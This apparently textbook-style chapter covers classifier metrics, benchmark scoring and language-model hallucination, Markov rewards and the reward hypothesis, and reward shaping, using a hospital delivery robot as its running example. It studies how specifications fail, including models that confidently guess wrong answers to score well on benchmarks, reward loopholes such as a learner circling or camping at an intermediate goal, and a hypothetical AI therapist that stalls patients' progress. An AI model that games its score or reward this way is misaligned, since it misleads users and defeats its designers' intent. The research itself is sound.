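Anyone who chooses a metric also chooses how much weight each kind of error gets, even if nobody has discussed it. Maximising recall alone ignores needless stops, while maximising precision alone ignores missed people, so a detector could reach 100% precision by reporting only the clearest person in 10,000 frames. Accuracy gives both mistakes equal weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

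Precision and recall make more sense when the number of cases a classifier can select is fixed in advance, for example because a hospital has a set number of intensive-care beds. The model that picks more of the right patients then makes fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. The health-care programmes that rank patients by predicted need are close to this case, but the robot is not, because it can stop as often as it has to.

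For independent decisions with a known threshold τ, Flores and colleagues recommend *net benefit*, which counts the true positives and subtracts τ/(1 − τ) for each false positive. At a threshold of 1%, 99 false alarms cancel out one person found. Per 10,000 frames, the sensitive detector scores 90 − 495/99 = 85, the reserved one scores 60 − 99/99 = 59, and the two that ignore the camera score 0.

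Often the exact threshold is unknown, and Flores and colleagues then recommend measures that average over many thresholds. One is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the probability and the label, which is equivalent to averaging the cost over all possible cost ratios with equal weight. Log loss gives more weight to extreme ratios. Neither is ideal for a hospital that knows only that missing a person is between 50 and 200 times as bad as a needless stop, so they also derive versions that average over a chosen range, here thresholds from about 0.5% to 2%.

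Researchers rarely work this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common metric for such classifiers, with a share of more than half.

### When a metric selects the model

Engineers train the person detector on log loss, so the training program never uses accuracy. But if they train twenty versions and keep the most accurate one, they are also carrying out a search, with accuracy as its specification. In a building where people appear in 1% of frames, this search would favour detectors that hardly ever report anyone, even though every candidate was trained on log loss.

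Large language models are selected in a similar way, on a much bigger scale. Developers compare them on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks, and publish the scores on leaderboards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these comparisons are one reason the models confidently state falsehoods. The team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

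The first of the two parts of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which log loss makes the model match the patterns of its training text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

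Later stages of training could teach the model to say "I don't know". The second part of the explanation concerns why this has not worked better. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and declining to answer scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p = 1/365. The same researchers report that OpenAI's published principles rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score, so by that ranking it is a misspecified goal.

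The proposed remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns

p − L(1 − p),

which is positive when p > L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for t = 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 3, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, while one with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This is the same exchange rate as in net benefit, with a wrong answer in the place of a false alarm.

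Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when appropriate and otherwise hold back. They call this an *open rubric*.

Their successor paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

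| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models had an instruction to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. This suggests that o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often rather than from greater factual knowledge.

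Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the choice of scoring would discourage a developer from reducing false answers. Four leading models of the time answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, with xAI's Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When wrong answers carried a penalty of 1, the method improved every model's score, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. With an open rubric, which states the penalty in the question, it also helped at a penalty of zero, but for that case the researchers had changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for penalizing wrong answers than for telling the model about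 the penalty.

### Objections to the guessing argument

The proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker, but a model may guess for other reasons. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues say a model guesses because it lacks the fact and because it gains nothing by declining to answer, but do not separate the two causes empirically. The SimpleQA comparison helps separate them, since instructions alone changed how often GPT-5-mini guessed, but it does not show that benchmarks made the models guess in the first place.

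There are two ways in which benchmarks could have this effect. One is through developers, whom scoreboards based on accuracy encourage to build models that guess, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers. The other is more direct, when developers use right-or-wrong grading as the reward in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that such rewards often worsen calibration and lead to more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. They had models state their confidence and added a Brier score for it to the reward, which improved both accuracy and calibration. This is good evidence for the direct route. The route through developers is plausible, but harder to test. (Reward hacking by language models belongs to the section on how reward functions go wrong.)

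In a blog reply also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, Abbott objects that Kalai and colleagues' argument confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. Pretraining does optimize for likely text rather than truth, but the first part of their argument depends on that fact, and the expected-score calculation holds however the model produces its guesses.

A more serious difficulty is that a penalty gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent scoring rule, and Kalai and colleagues' experiment supports it. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no consistency check, all four models they tested scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

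The right penalty also depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues write that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They concede that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial systems that look up answers in documents, therefore keeps its scoring rule secret to measure how cautious the products are as sold. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence.

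Finally, the score depends on what counts as declining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back when they should not act. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took no critical action but did not explain why. The benchmark counts this as a failure because a silent stop gives the user no information to act on. Giving these runs full credit would raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24.1 percentage points and noticeably change the ranking of the 17 models.

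### Whether benchmarks have changed

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four older benchmarks also give no credit for declining to answer. It adds that the advantage of guessing is clearest in multiple choice, where even a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average.

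Some newer tests penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions and a score from −100 to 100, on which a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy, at 54%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude Opus 4.5 has an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%. Gemini's score on the test is only three points higher than Claude's, at 13 to 10.

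Google DeepMind made a different change in November 2026, when it launched a benchmark of 544 prompts that tests whether models answer simple questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Requiring several right answers in a row lowers the expected score from guessing, but if wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing still scores higher on average than declining to answer.

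The effect on developers depends on the headline rankings. Version 4 of Artificial Analysis's overall index gave accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience a weight of 6.25% each. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) reports that version 5.0 gives accuracy 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. The 5% weight discourages guessing more than its size suggests, because the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't get right. If a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest, an extra guess raises its combined score only if the guess is more than about 67% likely to be right. But AA-Omniscience is only one of nine tests in the index. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, another test, HLE-Diamond, has a weight of 10% and is still graded simply as right or wrong.

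## Rewards and what they can express

The route learner's choices affect what comes next, whereas a person detector's answer has no effect on the next image it receives. If the robot takes the lift to the second floor, for example, it cannot use the ground-floor corridor a moment later. A specification for the route learner therefore has to score whole sequences of decisions, which a reward function does step by step.

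Researchers usually describe this kind of problem as a *Markov decision process*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards…*, define it by six components:

- the set of possible states
- the set of possible actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state
- the probabilities of the starting states
- a reward function R
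- a discount factor γ

The name comes from the mathematician Andrey Markov. In a Markov process, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. Similarly, a *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step, which means the current state and action and sometimes the next state. The return of a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

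A reward that depended on the whole history would be more flexible. But Abel and colleagues doubt that learners could handle such rewards in general, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

### The discount factor is part of the goal

Suppose the robot leaves the pharmacy with a tray. If it takes the direct route, it delivers the tray two steps from now and earns 6 points. If it detours to pick up a second tray, it delivers both five steps from now and earns 10 points. All other rewards are zero, so the returns are 6γ² and 10γ⁵.

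| γ | Direct route | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.84 | 3.28 | Direct |
| 0.9 | 4.86 | 5.90 | Detour |
| 0.99 | 5.88 | 9.51 | Detour |

The returns are equal when γ³ = 0.6, or γ ≈ 0.84. The rewards are the same in every row, so γ alone determines whether the first patient has to wait for the sake of the second. An engineer who lowers γ to make training run more smoothly also changes the goal.

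The goal can change even when γ stays the same. Suppose the engineers halve the length of a step so that the robot can decide more often, but leave γ at 0.9. The deliveries are now four and ten steps away, and their returns are 3.94 and 3.49, so the direct route has the higher return. To keep the old preference, the engineers would have to raise γ to the square root of 0.9, about 0.95.

### The reward hypothesis

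In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

This combines the claims that goals amount to preferences that rank any two outcomes, that averaging is the right way to deal with chance, that the value of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, and that one number per step is enough. Each claim can fail separately.

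Whether the hypothesis is true also depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is to follow one particular deterministic policy, it can always be expressed by a reward of 1 when the robot takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate consider this version of the question trivial and ask instead for a reward that ranks *all* policies correctly. One kind of task that Abel and colleagues allow, a set of acceptable policies, falls between these two cases.

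### A rule that no Markov reward can express

Suppose the robot goes back and forth between two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The staff do not mind which side it takes, as long as it is the same in both, so that they know where to expect it. The policies LL (left in both corridors) and RR are therefore acceptable, while LR (left in the first corridor, right in the second) and RL are not.

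Let the rewards for left and right be a_L and a_R in the first corridor and b_L and b_R in the second. Starting in the first corridor, the policy LR has the return

a_L + γb_R + γ²a_L + γ³b_R + … = (a_L + γb_R) / (1 − γ²).

The other three have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

G(LL) + G(RR) = (a_L + a_R + γb_L + γb_R) / (1 − γ²) = G(LR) + G(RL).

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. But the two sums are always equal, so no Markov reward expresses the rule.

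This is a relabelled version of an example from Abel and colleagues, in which the agent must choose different actions in the two states. They show that changing γ or the transition function does not help. They also prove that, for every kind of task they consider, some environment-task pairs have no matching Markov reward. Abel and Ho later restated the result for acceptable policies as holding in any finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for every acceptable action and 0 for the others always works.

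To see how often a set of acceptable policies has no matching reward, Abel and colleagues drew random sets, 200 at a time, for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose their goals at random, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often they will run into the problem.

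The same researchers found an efficient way to check whether any rewards can meet a given set of requirements. For any policy in a known environment, a program can calculate how often, with discounting, the agent will take each action in each state. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so a requirement such as "LL must beat LR" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A standard method called linear programming then either finds rewards that meet all the inequalities or shows that there are none.

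In one experiment, an agent moved through a grid world with a fire and slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to move in a safe direction and rely on a slip to make progress. With a reward that a program had designed for this task, Q-learning soon found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that were close but not quite the same. A reward that looks natural can therefore fail to express a task that another reward would express exactly.

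### The conditions under which the hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from preferences between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over finite histories, and judge policies by the prospects they produce. They prove that a matching Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

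The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and a hospital could break any of them.

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. The hospital breaks this axiom if it cannot rank a five-minute delay against a startled visitor but is not indifferent either. (If it were indifferent, making the delay a second shorter would settle the matter.)
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A committee can break this by majority vote. If the nurses rank three routes A, B, C, the pharmacists B, C, A and the porters C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
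- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. Suppose the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible with at most one complaint a day on average. It prefers plan A, with 40 deliveries and 1 complaint, to plan B, with 60 deliveries and 2 complaints. Now mix each of them half and half with plan C, which has 20 deliveries and no complaints. The mixture with A averages 30 deliveries and the mixture with B averages 40, both within the limit, so the preference reverses.
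- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The hospital breaks this if it would accept no probability of injury, however small, to save a minute. Taken literally, such a rule would keep the robot in its charging station, since every trip carries some risk.

If a designer's preferences satisfy these four axioms, there is a utility function u that gives each complete history a number, and the designer prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. If a reward could depend on the whole history, the hypothesis would already be true for such preferences, because the reward for each step could be the resulting change in utility.

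A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t·A stand for a first step t followed by the history A. For each step t, there must be a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any continuations A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

In other words, the first step may weaken the preference between two continuations, but by the same factor for every pair. The sum of rewards follows directly. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and we call the utility of the step alone its reward r(t), the equation becomes

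u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Applying this to one step after another gives a discounted sum.

The rule about the two corridors breaks the fifth axiom. The staff prefer the robot to keep to the same side in the second corridor as it did in the first. Changing the side it takes in the first corridor therefore reverses their preference between the two continuations, but multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it.

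In this theorem, the preferences determine the discount factor, which may vary from step to step. If it does vary, no single γ can represent those preferences.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task that people might well want to set. The first has several objectives. Suppose the robot serves two wards, and the hospital wants to maximise the average number of trays delivered per day to whichever ward has the lower average. One policy takes 8 trays a day to the first ward and none to the second, and another does the opposite. A third policy tosses a coin each morning to choose between them, so each ward gets 4 trays a day on average. The coin-tossing policy scores 4 by the hospital's rule, and the others score 0. But under any reward, its expected return is the average of the other two policies' returns, so it can't beat both.

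A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Except in degenerate cases, it therefore cannot express strict priorities, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, or the goal of maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

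The second kind of task involves risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model such caution with a utility that grows more slowly as the return increases, such as the square root of the return. With this utility, the certain return has a value of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected value of 1.66.

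If a robot's utility is the square root of its total points, no Markov reward can reproduce that utility in general, because the value of the next point depends on how many the robot already has. Suppose it must choose between 4 more points for certain and an even chance of 10 or nothing. If it has no points, the safe option has the higher expected utility (2 versus 1.58). If it already has 100 points, the gamble does (10.24 versus 10.20). A Markov reward is the same in both cases unless the state includes the running total.

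Skalse and Abate proved that if γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant. An engineer therefore cannot make the robot cautious by applying a nonlinear function to the returns that preserves their order. However, the theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including ones that are impossible in the actual building. Caution is hard to express when the score builds up during a trip, but if the robot gets its whole score at the end, as in Knox's example with −50 for a crash, the engineer can choose any number for each outcome.

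The third kind, *modal* tasks, concerns what the robot could do. An example is "always be able to return to the charging station". The robot does not have to go back, but it must not pass through a fire door that locks behind it. If the engineers know a building completely, they can express this with an ordinary reward that penalises the robot for entering any place from which it cannot return. But unless the instruction makes no real difference, no single reward expresses it in all buildings, because a new one-way door changes which places must be penalised.

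Skalse and Abate consider a separate list for each building inadequate, because reinforcement learning is meant to work in environments the designer does not know. This objection is reasonable for a robot that must work in many hospitals, but less serious for one that stays in a single building with an accurate floor plan.

In an earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate concluded from these three classes that Sutton's hypothesis is false. The title of their later paper, which refers to the limitations of Markovian rewards, describes the results better. The results refute the claim that one Markov reward can express every goal, but some of the inexpressible goals become expressible when the state contains more information.

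### Values without a common measure

Another objection to the reward hypothesis is that some goods cannot be measured on a common scale. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same units. Ruth Chang points out that a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater. If happiness and justice are like length and weight, preferences between them may be incomplete, which the completeness axiom rules out.

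A single choice between making a patient wait and startling a visitor does not establish an exchange rate between the two. The robot has to do something, and even standing still is a choice, but the hospital might accept either option today without agreeing that ten minutes of waiting are always worth one startled visitor.

A reward can still be compatible with an incomplete preference. When Abel and colleagues look for a reward that fits a partial ordering, they only require it to agree with the pairs that the designer has ranked. A reward can therefore guide the robot even if the objection is right, but it also settles trade-offs that the hospital has left open.

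The three philosophically minded critics want designers to know what the axioms exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they do not propose abandoning rewards.

### More memory or more rewards

The easiest way to handle the rule about the corridors is to enlarge the state. If the state includes the side that the robot took last, the engineers can give 1 point whenever the robot stays on that side. Adding a running total of points to the state would also solve the problem of risk. One systematic method, the reward machine, adds a small automaton that tracks progress. It is among the 17 kinds of specification that Subramani and colleagues compare. The drawback of enlarging the state is that the learner has more states to explore.

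Letting a reward depend on the entire history does not help when a preference violates independence, because the coin-tossing policy's expected return is still the average of the expected returns of the two policies it chooses between. For goals like the one about the two wards, designers need more than one reward, or a different rule for combining rewards.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several Markov rewards together can pick out every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. The corridor rule shows how this can work without memory. One score deducts a point for keeping left in the first corridor and a point for keeping right in the second. Another score deducts points for the opposite choices. If the robot may lose at most one point on each score per round, LR fails on the first score and RL on the second, while LL and RR pass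 both. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that this extra expressivity always requires violating at least one axiom.

Some would respond by rejecting the preferences and keeping the single reward. Psychologists have shown that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the same paper distinguishes how people behave from how they express their goals, and presumes that they can express their goals rationally. This defence is stronger for some axioms than for others. It is hard to see how a robot could serve a committee that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A limit on average complaints is odd because it can forbid a plan yet permit a coin toss between that plan and another, but hospitals do set such limits. Wanting the robot to stay on one side of the corridor is not irrational, and it breaks only the axiom that makes memory unnecessary.

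### Whether one reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. This hypothesis is about what an agent becomes by pursuing a goal, whereas an earlier claim by Sutton, who also co-wrote the paper, was about which goals rewards can represent. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble, for example, might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and perhaps even found a company. The paper's evidence includes AlphaZero, which learned a wide range of Go skills from a reward that was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

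Silver and colleagues also state that one reward signal can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about risk, which assumes a Markov reward. In Silver and colleagues' framework, the environment can respond to the whole history and the reward is part of its response, so the reward need not be Markov.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, that weighted combinations leave out some reasonable compromises. Suppose the hospital wants both wards to get trays every day, which rules out the coin toss, and the only policy that achieves this delivers 3 trays to each. With weights w and 1 − w for the two wards, this policy always scores 3. The policies that serve only one ward score 8w and 8(1 − w), and the larger score is always at least 4, so no choice of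 weights makes the compromise the best policy.

Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising one reward, and prefer to solve the general problem. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. This is mathematically correct, and a method that handles many rewards also handles one. But the argument about intelligence remains open, because one reward might still be enough to produce every ability that Silver and colleagues have in mind.

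Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals seek food, water, company and relief from pain, and the value of food in the brain rises with hunger, so the relative value of these goods is not fixed. This is weaker evidence against a single reward, because a reward function can account for hunger if the state includes it.

Their practical argument is more persuasive. If the route learner keeps separate estimates for speed, noise and safety, the hospital can change the balance between them without retraining it from scratch, and engineers can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single reward makes dangerous behaviour more likely, and they compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of an AI that turns all available resources into paperclips. They offer no experiment showing that several rewards would be safer. Each reward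 could still be a poor proxy, and somebody still has to decide how to combine them. But engineers who want strict priorities or a firm minimum do not have to imitate them with a weighted sum, because learning algorithms for both already exist, as Skalse and Abate point out.

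## How reward functions go wrong

Even when some reward expresses exactly what the hospital wants, the engineers still have to find it, and such a reward is often hard for the route learner to learn from. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and earns 20 points for a delivery. A learner that starts by moving at random may take a very long time to make its first delivery, and until then its rewards give no basis for favouring one corridor over another. Engineers therefore often add small rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*.

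### Points for progress

Suppose the ward is three steps from the pharmacy, and the engineers add 3 points for every step towards it. A step forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, while a step back still costs only 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the ward earns

2 + 0.99 × 2 + 0.99² × 22 = 25.5.

Pacing forever between the pharmacy and the next position earns (2 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) = 50.8, about twice as much, so the best policy under this reward never delivers anything.

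A simulated bicycle failed in the same way in 1998. Its designers, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Parr's 2024 slides, *Shaping*, give the example of a football robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball, so it touches the ball over and over and never tries to score.

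In the corridor, the remedy is to take the 3 points back whenever the robot steps away from the ward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, turned this idea into a general rule. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following bonus to the reward for a step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

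To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The first remaining term is zero if the potential is zero where trips end, and it also vanishes if the trip never ends, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the entire ranking of policies stays the same.

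In the corridor, the engineers could set the potential to −3 for each remaining step, which gives −9 at the pharmacy and 0 at the ward. Without the bonus, the direct route earns 16.6 and pacing forever earns −100. The bonus raises both totals by 9, to 25.6 and −91.

A bonus that doesn't change the goal affects only how the robot learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial estimates include the potentials. The potential is a first guess about which states are promising. Klassen points out that the ideal guess is each state's true *value*, the return that the best policy would earn from there. Engineers who knew these values wouldn't need a learner, but a rough estimate such as the distance to the ward can help. According to Parr, a bad guess can slow learning,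 but the damage is limited because the best policy remains the best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form can change the best policy in some environment. Engineers who use such a bonus therefore need to know something more about their environment. Parr explains that, without discounting, a bonus is safe if it adds up to zero around every loop, since the robot then gains nothing by going round. The bonus of 3 points for each step forward fails this test.

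### Treating a means as an end

The values that make an ideal potential can be disastrous when used directly as a reward, because the robot then collects reward for as long as it stays in a promising state. A potential-based bonus instead subtracts reward when the robot leaves such a state.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how severe this problem can be, using an example with only three states. In the hospital version, the robot is at the pharmacy, in the ward doorway with a tray, or handing the tray over. It has two actions, "move" and "stay".

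- At the pharmacy the reward is 0. "Move" takes the robot to the doorway with probability ε, for example because a tray is seldom ready, and otherwise it remains where it is.
- In the doorway the reward is −1, because the robot is blocking the way. "Move" always leads to the handover.
- The handover earns M points, and the robot then returns to the pharmacy whatever it does.

The hospital wants the highest average reward per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a robot that always moves spends on average 100 steps at the pharmacy for every one step in the doorway and one step handing over. Its average reward is (0 − 1 + 20) / 102 = 0.186, the best possible.

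Now suppose an engineer gives the robot 1 point instead of −1 for being in the doorway, reasoning that it must pass through there to deliver anything.

| Policy | Average under the true reward | Average under the engineer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Stay at the pharmacy | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the doorway | −1 | 1 |

The engineer's reward makes standing in the doorway forever the best policy, though it is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Even 0.2 points for the doorway would be enough to cause this, since staying is better whenever the doorway reward x exceeds (x + 20) / 102, which happens when x is above about 0.198.

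Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake by β, the share of value mixed into the reward, so that the robot receives (1 − β) × reward + β × value. In their setting, a state's value is how much more reward the robot can expect starting there than its long-run average. If the pharmacy's value is set to 0, the doorway's is 18.6 and the handover's is 19.8. With these numbers, the robot stays in the doorway once β exceeds about 6%. For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is 0.2%. They prove that for any β above zero, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst one under the true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

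The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues identify two properties they expect to cause the same problem elsewhere. The robot can only rarely reach high-reward states, and it can occupy some low-reward but high-value states as often as it chooses. The first property matters a great deal. If a tray were ready half the time (ε = 0.5, with M still 20), β would have to exceed 63% for the robot to stay in the doorway.

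The same mistake can arise when a reward is learned from people instead of written by an engineer. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the reward is fitted on the assumption that they choose the clip with more reward. But people also prefer a clip that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and people judge by reward plus the value of the final state, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, this produces the worst policy for any M above about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. Longer clips weaken the effect but do not remove it.

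In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, an agent with a learned reward similarly climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This matches the theorem only roughly, because a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

A hospital would soon notice a robot that never left the doorway, and the engineers would remove the bonus, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the next version may get stuck at some other intermediate goal. They also imagine a harder case to spot, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward comes from transcripts of professionals, who begin by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient brings no further reward, so the therapist could keep setting one-minute exercises instead of moving on to longer ones.

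### Rewards in 19 driving papers

The examples so far are small or invented. Knox and colleagues studied how researchers design rewards for a serious task, autonomous driving. They examined 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to it, ten of them in detail, and drew up eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning that it may have one.

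1. *Unsafe shaping*: the reward pays for a way of driving rather than an outcome, with no guarantee like the one for potentials.
2. *Wrong order*: it ranks two trips the opposite way from what people agree on.
3. *Wrong risk tolerance*: it accepts gambles that people would refuse.
4. *Loopholes*: trained policies show a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward encourages.
5. *Missing attributes*: it leaves out something that matters, such as the passengers' comfort.
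6. *Redundant attributes*: it counts the same outcome twice. For example, a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car.
7. *Trial and error*: the designers adjusted the reward until the learner behaved well.
8. *Incomplete description*: the publication omits the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a trip.

Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping, and two more arguably did. Some rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalised them for changing lanes. The penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The researchers studied ten of the publications closely, including eight of the thirteen that used shaping. None of these eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

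For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could calculate the scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of those nine the car that crashed scored higher.

The third check asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. If p is the probability of a successful trip, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

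G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

With the earlier scores of −50 for a crash, 0 for staying idle and 10 for success, p is 5/6, or five successful trips per crash. If a successful trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. To require a million kilometres per crash with the same score for success, the engineers would have to set the crash score at about −1,000,000.

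None of the nine driving rewards demanded as much safety as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. The strictest would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

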